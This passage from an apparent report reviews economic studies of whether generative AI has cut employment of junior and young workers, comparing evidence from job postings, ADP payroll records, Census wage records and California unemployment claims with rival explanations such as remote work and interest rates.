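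Adopters were a different kind of firm to begin with, as their averages over 2015–2025 show.

| Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
| Junior share of employees | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in highly exposed occupations | 47% | 22% |
| Share of firms in the information sector | 24% | 6% |
| Share of firms in professional services | 28% | 15% |

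Firms that adopted AI may have cut junior hiring after 2022 for other reasons. Interest rates rose sharply, and technology companies that had over-hired during the pandemic pulled back. Hosseini and Lichtinger's second comparison allows junior and senior employment to follow separate paths in each industry, so a general slump in junior technology jobs shouldn't drive the result. They also tested how adopters had reacted to unexpected interest-rate changes between 2015 and 2021, and found that adopters grew slightly faster than other firms after a surprise increase. This is reassuring, but rates rose far more in 2022 and 2023 than in those years.

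The hiring boom is harder to rule out as an explanation. At firms that adopted AI, junior employment in highly exposed occupations had been growing faster than in less exposed ones for years, and by late 2022 it had gained about 14 log points (roughly 15 percent) relative to 2018. About half of that gain was gone by early 2025. AI could have caused the reversal, but so could the end of a boom in particular jobs at particular firms. Senior employment in the same occupations kept growing, which is evidence against a simple bust unless firms cut their newest hires first.

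Many firms that use AI never post an integrator advert. Early in 2025 about 7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, almost twice the share that Hosseini and Lichtinger identify. The true gap is probably wider, because their sample leaves out firms that hired fewer than twenty people after January 2021, and small firms generally report less AI use. Alder would be in the comparison group, where its drop in clerks would make the effect of AI look smaller. If AI cut junior employment by 10% wherever firms used it, and a fifth of the firms counted as non-adopters also used it, the comparison would show a fall of 8%. Hosseini and Lichtinger call their measure conservative for this reason. But it can also count non-users as adopters, because it includes firms that install AI for clients, assuming they use it themselves.

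Junior employment at the firms that eventually adopted AI began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, but only about 5% of them had posted their first integrator advert by the end of 2022. That is about 500 firms, or 30 a month from September 2021. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT changed what firms expected, and that firms slowed hiring for jobs they thought AI would soon do. Mentions of AI in company earnings calls did rise steeply at the time. But if firms cut back in anticipation, junior employment should fall before the first integrator advert. When the researchers lined firms up by the date of that advert, they found no fall in the eight quarters before it and an 8% fall over the eight quarters after. The advert's date may be a poor guide to when a firm started using AI, but then it is unclear what change in the firm the 8% fall follows.

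Even a perfect comparison between firms wouldn't measure how many jobs the economy lost. A gap of 9% could mean that adopters cut 9% of their juniors and other firms changed nothing, or that adopters kept theirs while other firms increased theirs by 9%. The adopters in the sample have 16% of employment, so if other firms didn't react, junior jobs overall would fall by less than 1.5%. But other firms do react, by hiring the people that adopters turn away or by losing work to adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that their results don't carry over to the whole economy without further assumptions.

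### Why a posting is not a hire

Suppose a firm keeps one standing advert for claims clerks on its website all year and hires eighteen people through it. If it stops hiring clerks and takes the advert down, its vacancy count falls by one. The same change at a rival that posts a separate advert for each clerk would lower the count by eighteen. Recruitment agencies also distort the counts because they advertise jobs at other companies. Hosseini and Lichtinger dropped the 1% of firms with the most adverts per hire after finding that many of them were recruitment intermediaries.

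AI also changes how many adverts employers post. In a field experiment on an online labor market, Wiles and Horton (2025, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*) offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job advert. Those employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post the job, but the number of matches between employers and workers didn't rise. The extra adverts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the AI-assisted adverts were more generic and contained less information for applicants.

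In an earlier draft of the same study, *More, but Worse* (2024), employers who were offered AI help were 20% more likely to post a job and 18% less likely to make a hire. If the second figure applies to the jobs they posted, the number of hires barely changes (1.20 × 0.82 = 0.98).

This effect could hide displacement in postings data. If every employer reacted as those in the experiment did, the total number of adverts could stay level even if the number employers would have posted without AI help in writing them fell by 16% (1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84). The effect is probably smaller at large companies, though nobody knows by how much, because managers there may need budget approval before advertising a job, which a faster first draft doesn't speed up. The bias is also likely to be worst in the office jobs that researchers most want to watch, if the managers who hire for them use AI more. More generic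 adverts may also make it harder for software to identify the skills a job requires.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler argue that it is too early to blame AI for the decline in junior hiring, because working from home spread through much the same occupations shortly before. They combined 407 million Lightcast adverts with Revelio's records of 243 million new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires fell to 8–11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

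In a simple model of a firm, a junior worker takes up some of a senior colleague's time but benefits the firm later by learning enough to become senior. When people work at home in this model, supervising a junior takes more of the senior's time and the junior learns more slowly. Both changes make an experienced applicant a better choice, even if no software has taken over the junior's work.

The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly those that people can do at home. Lambert and Schindler ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the rankings. Software developers are near the top of both and janitors near the bottom. If remote work had caused the whole decline in junior hiring, a study of AI exposure alone would still show that exposed occupations hired fewer juniors.

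Their solution is to estimate both effects at the same time:

change in junior share = a × remote-work exposure + b × AI exposure + other factors.

The effects of AI exposure and remote-work exposure can be separated only through occupations that score high on one measure and lower on the other. Either exposure looks like a cause when the equation omits the other. In the firm-level data, a one-standard-deviation increase in remote-work exposure is associated with a 1.88-point fall in the junior share of new hires, and the same increase in AI exposure with a 1.59-point fall. When the equation includes both, the falls are 1.57 points for remote work and 0.45 for AI. For the share of adverts that ask for three years' experience or less, including both changes the sign of the AI effect.

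Firms that offered remote work in their adverts in 2021 and 2022 shifted away from early-career workers by a further 1.0 to 1.3 points compared with firms that had similar mixes of occupations. The researchers illustrate the exposure results by comparing financial analysts with construction carpenters. By 2025, about one in twenty new hires for analyst jobs had switched from junior to senior relative to carpenters, and about one in 33 adverts had raised its experience requirement above three years.

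The test is somewhat uneven because it measures remote work by what employers offered but AI by the 2023 exposure scores, which rate task descriptions. A poor measure of AI could make its effect look too small. Lambert and Schindler simulated this by adding random errors to the AI scores, and even when half of the variation was error, the test wrongly attributed the effect to remote work in fewer than 5% of runs. But the scores may be systematically wrong, for example about tasks that depend on software nobody had built in 2023. The researchers say that they had no measure of actual AI adoption to match their measure of remote work, and that their results don't rule out strong effects of AI.

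The timing of the relative decline in junior hiring gives some support to remote work as an explanation. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in his newsletter Forked Lightning, the economist David Deming points out that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Lambert and Schindler put the clear break in late 2022, which is still early for AI to have replaced much work. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) reports that the economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report from payroll records that AI exposure still predicts a decline in the junior share of hires after they account for remote work.

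Hosseini and Lichtinger's result doesn't depend on exposure scores in the same way, since they compare firms by what they advertise for, but it could still partly reflect remote work. Their adopters are often software and professional-services firms, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that firms that took up remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI afterwards. Subtracting the change in senior staff at the same firm wouldn't fix this, because remote work is thought to hurt juniors more. Deming's title also suggests that remote work may have made office tasks easier to hand to AI, in which case some of the decline would be due to the two together.

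### What postings showed in 2026

Total postings show little sign of an AI effect. Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026) of the New York Fed, in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?*, tested whether Lightcast adverts for AI-exposed occupations had fallen more than others since ChatGPT's release. Hiring had slowed overall, but they found little indication of a separate decline due to AI. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (FEDS Notes, March 2026) combined Lightcast adverts with Census Bureau business survey data and found no reduction in postings in the industries or firms that had adopted more AI.

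This seems to contradict Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that total postings fell at adopters relative to other firms from early 2023. The two studies define adoption differently, and Hosseini and Lichtinger's baseline for postings is weak. Their advert data begin in September 2021, so they measure the fall against a few months in late 2021, during the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. A firm that was merely returning to normal hiring would show a decline.

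Neither of the 2026 studies rules out losses among beginners. According to the Federal Reserve note, which looked at total postings in a firm or industry, firms may have cut some occupations while advertising more for others. If Alder replaced its advert for clerks with one for an experienced claims specialist, its total number of postings wouldn't change.

Temple University cites data from the job site ZipRecruiter showing that entry-level jobs fell from 43.4% of postings in March 2023 to 38.6% in March 2026. If the total number of postings had stayed the same, that would mean 11% fewer entry-level ones. The share would also fall if employers began asking for more experience for the same work, which would hurt beginners but would not be displacement. A 2025 analysis by Simon at Revelio Labs, which Hosseini and Lichtinger summarize, found a much larger drop of more than 35% in entry-level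 postings after January 2023. In the same analysis, each 10-point increase in an occupation's AI exposure predicted 11% lower demand for entry-level workers and 7% higher demand for senior ones. The overall drop includes the general slowdown, so the exposure estimates are better evidence about AI, but they are subject to the objection about remote work.

Lodefalk (2026) considers interest rates as an alternative to AI in explaining why US job openings fell by more than 30% after November 2022 while share prices rose by more than 70%. Swedish data allow a tighter comparison because researchers can combine job postings with official employment registers. In a study that Hosseini and Lichtinger describe, Lodefalk and colleagues used Swedish data to compare occupations within the same employers. After ChatGPT's release, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations fell by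 about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of workers over 50 rose slightly. Comparing occupations within an employer controls for shocks to the whole firm, such as more expensive credit, but not for shocks that affect office jobs more than others.

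## ADP payroll records and the employment of young workers

Payroll files record hires and departures, which job adverts do not. ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, serves firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a sample of its files to show that employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations was falling behind that of others their age. Their August 2026 revision, which extends the data to June 2026, puts employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations 19% below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. They call this an early, descriptive indicator and do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

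### From payroll files to exposure groups

Firms join and leave ADP's client list or close, so a count of everyone on its files would mix hiring with changes in the client list. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore keep only firms with pay records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a balanced panel. Among these firms they count full-time workers under 70, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. For trends before the pandemic, they use a smaller panel of firms present since January 2018.

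A balanced panel contains only firms present for the whole period, so its employment growth looks stronger than the economy's. Employment in the ADP panel grew by 6.3% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, while private employment in the official statistics grew by 2.8%. When the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample, the ADP employment count fell by 3.7%. The panel also overrepresents manufacturers, wholesalers and large firms, underrepresents shops and restaurants, and includes hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees.

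Payroll files are organized around pay, and their occupation data is less complete. ADP's research staff assign more than 7,000 standardized job titles to government occupation codes, but about 30% of workers have no title on file. Where possible, the researchers use the worker's most recent earlier code or, if there is none, the next one recorded. For example, if an employer first recorded a clerk's title in 2024, the worker would also be counted as a clerk in 2022.

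Filling in missing codes affects the size of the result. When the researchers borrowed both earlier and later codes, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations was 12% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022. It was 7% lower when they borrowed only earlier codes and 8% lower with no filling. They conclude that their findings don't depend on this choice, and employment did fall in all three versions. But borrowing later codes can add workers to November 2022 and not to June 2026, the last month in the data, which probably exaggerates the fall among recent hires. Less exposed occupations have the same problem, so much of it should cancel out when the two groups are compared.

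The researchers rank occupations by the β exposure score described earlier, divide them into fifths, and split each fifth into six age bands. The least exposed fifth includes hand movers, housekeepers and plumbers. The most exposed includes accountants, software developers, receptionists and insurance claims clerks, so Alder's clerks would be there too. The fifths contain very different numbers of workers. In the similar sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which tracks these results publicly, the most exposed fifth accounts for 38.3% of employment and the least exposed for 6.4%.

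### How 11% and 10% make 19%

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline follows from dividing one by the other:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, a shortfall of 19%

Suppose the firms in the panel began with 1,000 young workers in exposed occupations. If that group had grown as fast as the rest, it would have had 1,100 workers in June 2026. It had 890, which is 210 (19%) fewer.

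The calculation needs no statistical model, but it assumes that young employment in exposed occupations would otherwise have grown by 10%, as it did in less exposed ones. That is doubtful if some of the people who failed to get an exposed job took a less exposed one, because they add to the comparison group's growth. About 57% of the panel's young workers were in the two exposed fifths in November 2022, so of every 1,000, 570 were in exposed jobs and 430 in others. After the changes in employment, those numbers become 507 and 473. If half of the 63 missing from exposed jobs found work in the less exposed group, that group would have grown by less than 3% without them, and the shortfall would be about 13%.

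Nobody knows how many young people took this route. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between exposure groups, but switching rates leave out graduates who never got an exposed job.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed fifths, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%, much like employment in less exposed occupations. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and 6% in the whole panel, and the researchers report no evidence of widespread, economy-wide displacement. This is compatible with the decline among young workers because they are a small group. They made up 7.4% of the dashboard's sample in November 2022, so an 11% fall among 57% of them comes to less than half a percent of all jobs. The growth in exposed occupations does not rule out some displacement among older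 workers too, since employment might have grown faster without AI.

### Why the researchers dropped their earlier estimates

The first version of the study reported a relative decline of 13%, and the November 2025 version, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues based on data through September, reported 16%. Both numbers came from a regression that compares young workers within the same firm. In simplified form:

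log of expected employment = firm-and-month effect + firm-and-group effect + exposure effect

The firm-and-month effect controls for anything that changes all of a firm's jobs by the same proportion, such as Alder losing a large client. The firm-and-group effect controls for each firm's usual mix of occupations. The remaining variation is the change in a firm's employment of exposed young workers relative to its employment of the least exposed ones.

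In the 2026 revision, this method gives smaller declines, of about 7% for the most exposed fifth and 10% for the next. When the researchers required firms to have more workers in each group, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank to 5 or 6% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, while the next fifth still showed a clear decline of about 12%. The most exposed fifth therefore did not have the largest decline, which does not fit a simple AI explanation well.

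Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) now lead with the raw comparison because it requires no modelling choices, as they explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision. After they improved how they match ADP's occupation codes to the exposure scores and began filling in missing codes, the raw pattern stayed much the same, but the firm-adjusted estimates became more sensitive to those choices.

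The sequence 13%, 16%, 19% therefore mixes two measures. On the raw measure, the shortfall widened from 15% in the data through July 2025 to 19% in the data through June 2026, a slower increase than the three headline figures suggest. The raw measure also doesn't adjust for differences between firms. The firm-adjusted decline of 7 to 10% suggests that a good part of the 19% arises because firms that employ many exposed young workers grew more slowly than the rest. AI may have slowed those firms, in which case the adjustment removes some of its effect, but other causes are also possible.

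### Hiring, automation and pay

The fall came from hiring, as at Alder. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate hiring and separation rates by dividing the number of people who joined or left in the past year by the headcount a year earlier. Both rates have dropped since 2022 for every age group. Among young workers, the hiring rate fell more in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, while the separation rate fell at least as much. Widespread layoffs would have pushed separations up.

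A hiring freeze shows up quickly in the 22-to-25 age band, because everyone leaves it at 26. If Alder had twenty clerks in that band and stopped hiring, about five would turn 26 within a year, even if nobody quit. They would move into the 26-to-30 band and keep its numbers up for a while. A freeze in occupations exposed to AI, whatever its cause, would therefore produce a steep fall in employment among the youngest workers and little change among older ones. This makes the contrast between age groups weaker evidence for AI than it first appears.

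Rodgers and Kassens (2026) make a related objection in a blog post for the St. Louis Fed, *It's (Still) the Business Cycle*. They argue that employers have been hiring little and firing little, which hurts people just starting out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues develop this objection further, noting that exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers enter at 22 or later and depend on hiring at that age. They reply that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

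Anthropic's index of requests to Claude separates automating use, where the model does a task with little human involvement, from complementary use, where a person works on the task with the model. Accountants, receptionists and customer service representatives rank high on automating use. In a regression that included both kinds of use and total use, occupations one standard deviation higher on automating use had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25. The difference was under 4 points for ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for the oldest workers. Complementary use had no significant link with young workers' employment, but it was associated with growth about 2 points higher for workers in their forties.

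Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence on the mechanism. The result held with newer releases of the index, though the estimate was slightly smaller, at 8 points. It is still a correlation between occupations. The jobs that rank highest on complementary use include chief executives and registered nurses, and demand for nurses depends on many things besides software. The index also covers only users of one company's model, who may not use AI the way a claims department would.

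ADP records each worker's base salary, and after adjusting for inflation the researchers found little difference in its growth by age or exposure to AI. Average pay can mislead because a firm that stops hiring beginners is left with longer-serving, better-paid staff, so they looked separately at people who stayed with their employer and at new hires. Base pay for those who stayed grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages, and starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. The data exclude bonuses, commissions and equity, which are largest in the well-paid occupations that are most exposed.

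Base pay also covers only the people who were hired. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that new graduates in the most exposed fields had initial earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A graduate who wanted to be a claims analyst but took a job in a shop would lower the Census figure without changing Alder's pay scale.

### Rival explanations

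Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared about 600 occupations to measure how much less employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew in the fifth most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. They then tested other explanations for the gap by adding a control for each. For example, if interest rates had caused the gap, controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates should shrink it. The table shows the gap in percentage points from November 2022 to June 2026.

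| Control added | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

**Trends before ChatGPT.** Frank and colleagues (2026) documented that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the same thing in the longer ADP panel. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, as office jobs held up better during the pandemic, and then began to fall. It was back at roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and has since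 dropped another 17 or 18 points.

They reply that the end of a pandemic boom would have brought the gap back to its old level and left it there, but the fall went on for more than three years. This answers the claim that the whole decline is a return to normal, but it is a weaker answer to the possibility of a longer decline that began before ChatGPT. The exposed occupations lost about 13 points in the two and a half years before ChatGPT and 17 or 18 in the three and a half years after it, or roughly five points a year in both periods. AI could explain the second period only if its effect began at about the time the pandemic correction ended. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, with the broadest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier ones are probably due to other factors.

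**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), among others, suggest in *Looking for the Ladder* that this, rather than AI, could have caused the employment gap. At their suggestion, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added published estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to monetary policy, and the gap barely changed. In general, the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, have low AI exposure. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked.

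The sensitivity estimates, however, come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, so they may miss how higher interest rates affected technology firms and other employers of office staff in 2022. The gap extends well beyond software companies, which partly answers this concern. Leaving out computer occupations changed the gap by less than half a point, and leaving out technology firms reduced it from 19.3 to 16.6 points.

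Lambert and Schindler's rival explanation, that working from home made beginners costlier to supervise, accounts for little of the ADP gap, which stays between 15 and 19 points with either control. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people can't easily do at home, such as bank tellers, receptionists and office clerks. Some of the disagreement may come from how the two teams define a junior. Lambert and Schindler use Revelio's seniority levels, while the ADP study uses age. The ADP study would therefore count a 24-year-old with a senior title as a junior but not a 40-year-old starting a new career, and Lambert and Schindler would do the reverse.

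The share of workers with a degree is the control that matters most. Controlling for it reduces the gap from about 18 points to 9 in the longer panel and from 19 to 6 in the shorter one, where the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. The 9-point estimate has a standard error of 5.3, so the data are compatible with anything from no gap to one of nearly 20 points.

Which estimate is better depends on why education matters. Students who finished school during the pandemic may have learned less, and employers may have become warier of hiring graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. In that case, controlling for education removes a distortion, and 9 points is the better estimate. But generative AI may be good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach. Controlling for education would then remove part of AI's own effect, and 18 points would be closer to the truth.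 Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. Graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so the data contain few cases that could separate the effect of education from that of exposure.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen also looked at graduate and non-graduate occupations separately. Where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed occupations shrank while the least exposed grew, and the pattern reached workers up to the age of 30. Poorer college education can't explain this, since most of these workers don't have degrees. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall but differed little between more and less exposed occupations. This result is harder to reconcile with AI, since people expected its effects to be greatest in graduate office work. The exposure scores may be too crude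 to rank one graduate occupation against another, or something else may be holding back young graduates in general.

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would be a more direct test, but ADP removes firms' names, so the researchers can't match them to adverts or surveys. Instead, they grouped states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest use. This is consistent with an AI explanation, although states that adopt new software early also differ from others in their industries and in how strongly they boomed after the pandemic.

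### Checking against household surveys

If the ADP gap exists nationwide, household surveys should show it too. The monthly Current Population Survey, the source of the unemployment rate, is too small to test this. It covers about 60,000 households but only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month, and its estimates for such groups often change by 20% or more from one month to the next.

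The American Community Survey, a much larger annual survey by the Census Bureau, allows a better comparison, though only up to 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds between 2022 and 2024 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. Growth in the most exposed fifth was 13.2 points lower in the ADP panel and 2.2 points lower in the survey. The survey estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher, which includes zero and excludes the ADP figure.

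Several things could explain the difference. ADP counts full-time employees, while the survey also covers part-timers, the self-employed and the armed forces. However, restricting the survey to similar workers left the gap at 1.9 points. The mix of industries matters a little. Professional services, information and finance employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP panel and 22% of those in the survey. Within that group of industries, the gaps are similar, at 23 points in ADP and 21 in the survey.

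The ADP records and the household survey disagree mostly in education, health and public administration. In this sector, the most exposed occupations grew 7 points slower than the least exposed in the ADP data but 25 points faster in the survey. The sector has about a quarter of the survey's young workers, so this 32-point difference accounts for roughly 8 points overall, which is most of the discrepancy. ADP is a poor guide to this sector because public administration makes up only 1.5% of employment in its panel. The household survey therefore supports the ADP result for white-collar work in private firms, but not for the economy as a whole.

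Each survey respondent has a weight, the number of people they represent in the population. In 2024 the Census Bureau substantially revised these weights to improve its estimates of immigration. It advised users to compare percentages rather than totals across years where possible, but the ADP study requires totals. Counting respondents without weights roughly doubles the survey's gap to 4.7 points, which is still about a third of ADP's.

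Part of the ADP gap may therefore reflect which firms use ADP. Large, established firms may have cut back on beginners while start-ups and small firms outside the panel hired some of them. The panel would count the jobs lost in such a shift but not those gained. The researchers warn against applying their figures to the whole economy, but add that government wage records analyzed by Tucker, discussed in the next section, show the same pattern by age and industry.

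More recently, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment in the Current Population Survey for June to August 2026, the first summer in which they thought AI use at work might be widespread enough for its effects to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who said they wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly over time either.

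The ADP data and Fairlie and Wu's result conflict less than they seem to. In the ADP panel, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2% in three and a half years, because growth in other jobs offset most of the loss in exposed ones. A graduate who can't find an accounting job and takes a warehouse job is still employed, so the change doesn't raise the unemployment rate. Fairlie and Wu's result is evidence against a large rise in unemployment so far, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one, because a household survey includes few recent graduates in any month.

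### The monthly dashboard

In the summer of 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP's research arm turned the study into a monthly series. According to the lab, the panel covers 25,000 firms with a five-year history at ADP. These firms employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022. The panel moves forward one month with each update, so firms enter and drop out, and small changes between releases can come from changes in which firms are included rather than from the labor market.

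ADP Research publishes its figures after a short delay, and those for June 2026 were out by July 22. In June, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower than a year earlier. In *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's monthly post on the results, Richardson reported a 3% drop for July, the thirty-fourth consecutive month of year-over-year decline. Employment of young workers in the least exposed jobs was flat. Among workers of all ages, employment grew over the year by 0.1% in highly exposed occupations and by 1.1% in the least exposed.

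These yearly changes are smaller than the 19% because they cover twelve months rather than three and a half years. A difference of 3 or 4 points a year would still widen the gap, though a little more slowly than the average since 2022. The decline has also reached 26-to-30-year-olds, whose employment in July was 2.1% lower than a year earlier in highly exposed jobs but 1.8% higher in the least exposed jobs. Some of this decline would happen even if firms treated that group no differently, because firms hired fewer young workers in earlier years, and those workers are now turning 26.

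The dashboard also splits the results by sex. In the version updated in October 2026, employment of young women fell over the previous year by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth and by 3.6% in the least exposed. Employment of young men fell by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed. The difference linked to exposure was therefore about 4 percentage points for men and less than 2 for women.

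The series gives governments a count of workers by age and detailed occupation within weeks, which no official source does. It can't show which firms use AI or why they hire fewer people, so it can help identify occupations to investigate but can't establish the cause. Outsiders can download the results for each occupation, but the payroll records themselves are confidential. ADP supports the Stanford lab financially and may review the research to prevent the release of confidential information. A labor department that relied on the series could not audit the records behind it or continue it if ADP stopped sharing them.

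## Government wage records linked to AI use

State pay records cover far more employers than ADP's, and companies can't stop supplying them. Employers file them quarterly for unemployment insurance, because states use past earnings to decide who qualifies. Most of the records don't include job titles, so they would show that Alder had fewer workers but not that the missing ones were clerks.

### From quarterly reports to public tables

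Employers send their reports to the state workforce agency, which passes them to the Census Bureau for its Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics program. According to Beech, the program uses Social Security numbers to link workers to employers and takes some demographic details from Social Security files. The linked data follow each person from job to job. If a clerk leaves Alder in March, earns nothing over the summer and starts at a hospital in October, the data show all three stages. ADP's records would not include the hospital job if the hospital used another payroll company.

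Census publishes tables from these data, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which count employment, hires and separations by state, industry and age group. The data also distinguish hiring that expands a firm from backfill, which replaces people who have left:

backfill hires = hires − jobs added.

In an ordinary year, Alder hires eighteen clerks and adds no jobs, so all eighteen hires are backfill. In the year it introduces the AI system, it hires no one, so backfill is zero. Wage records can therefore show jobs lost because a firm stops replacing workers who leave, which a count of layoffs misses.

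The data take four to six months to become available. First-quarter figures would appear between the end of July and the end of September. They would show Alder four or five clerks short, although by then it would be ten to thirteen short.

The records usually lack hours as well as occupation. Suppose a clerk's quarterly pay falls from $10,000 to $8,000. The employer may have cut the clerk's hours from 500 to 400 at $20 an hour, which could be displacement, or it may have kept the hours and cut the rate to $16. The records look the same in both cases. They also leave out independent contractors, so a firm that replaced its clerks with freelancers would appear to have eliminated the work.

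### Young workers in exposed industries

Without data on occupations, a researcher has to rank industries rather than jobs by AI exposure. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, ranks each combination of industry and state by exposure and compares the most exposed fifth with the others before and after ChatGPT's release. Over the ten quarters after the release, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth, after statistical adjustment, and held steady in less exposed industries. Most of the fall came from a drop in hiring that began immediately after the release.

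This makes it less likely that the ADP result is only a quirk of ADP's clients, because wage records also cover the start-ups and very small firms that the ADP panel mostly leaves out.

Ranking industries is an imprecise method, however. If clerks are a third of an insurer's young staff and the insurer cuts them by 30%, its young employment falls by only 10%, so a 12% fall across an industry could hide a much steeper one in a few occupations. The 12% fall could also come from a general slump in industries that employ many office workers. Tucker found that a few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth, but that exposure is linked to lower young employment within most sectors. This makes a slump confined to technology or finance a less likely explanation.

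The hiring rate for young workers had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because fewer of them were employed. The rate is hires divided by employment. An industry with 1,000 young workers that hires 200 in a quarter has a rate of 20%. If employment falls to 880, 176 hires are enough to bring the rate back to 20%. A government that watched only the rate would conclude that the problem was over, even though the industry still employed 120 fewer young workers.

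Tucker also looked for other causes. Industries with high AI exposure were not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates, although such changes up to 2023 could account for as much as a quarter of the relative decline in young employment, or about three of the twelve points. Some estimates also suggest that hiring, separations and employment began to shift around the start of the pandemic, which would fit remote work or rising education levels as a cause. But when ChatGPT came out, backfill hires of young workers fell abruptly relative to those of older workers in the same industries, and gradual changes like these do not explain a sudden drop well.

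The speed of the drop also counts against the AI explanation. The Census Bureau found in September 2023 that only 3.7% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services, so few firms could have replaced much work with it in the first months. Employers may have held back on hiring because they anticipated AI's effects, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested, or something else may have changed in late 2022. Wage records can be used to date the fall in hiring to within a quarter, but not to tell which explanation is right without data on which firms used AI.

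### Unemployment claims in California

Applications for unemployment insurance are another source of records. In California, applicants choose their previous occupation from a menu, so the state has occupation data that wage records lack. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched these occupations to AI exposure scores. They work with the state's Employment Development Department through the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California.

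The analysis uses both the 2023 β scores and a measure of how often people use Claude for an occupation's tasks. Occupations in the top quarter of scores count as high-exposure and those in the bottom quarter as low-exposure. On the β measure, the cutoffs are 0.49 and 0.12.

Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3% of initial claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017–2019. The researchers do not consider the increase statistically significant, and they found no sign of a surge in AI-related layoffs statewide through May 2026. Even a significant increase would be hard to interpret without employment figures for these occupations, since claims also rise when an occupation grows.

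Claims did rise in some groups. Monthly claims from bachelor's degree holders in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from highly exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area. Claims from these occupations rose sharply in the information and professional services industries in 2023, when technology companies were laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic.

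Hyman and colleagues think that the pandemic explains the initial rise in 2023 but not why claims remained high into 2026. That is reasonable, but other factors they mention, such as high interest rates and weak hiring in technology, could also explain the later claims. The average AI exposure of Bay Area claims began to rise several months before ChatGPT came out, so at least part of the trend has another cause.

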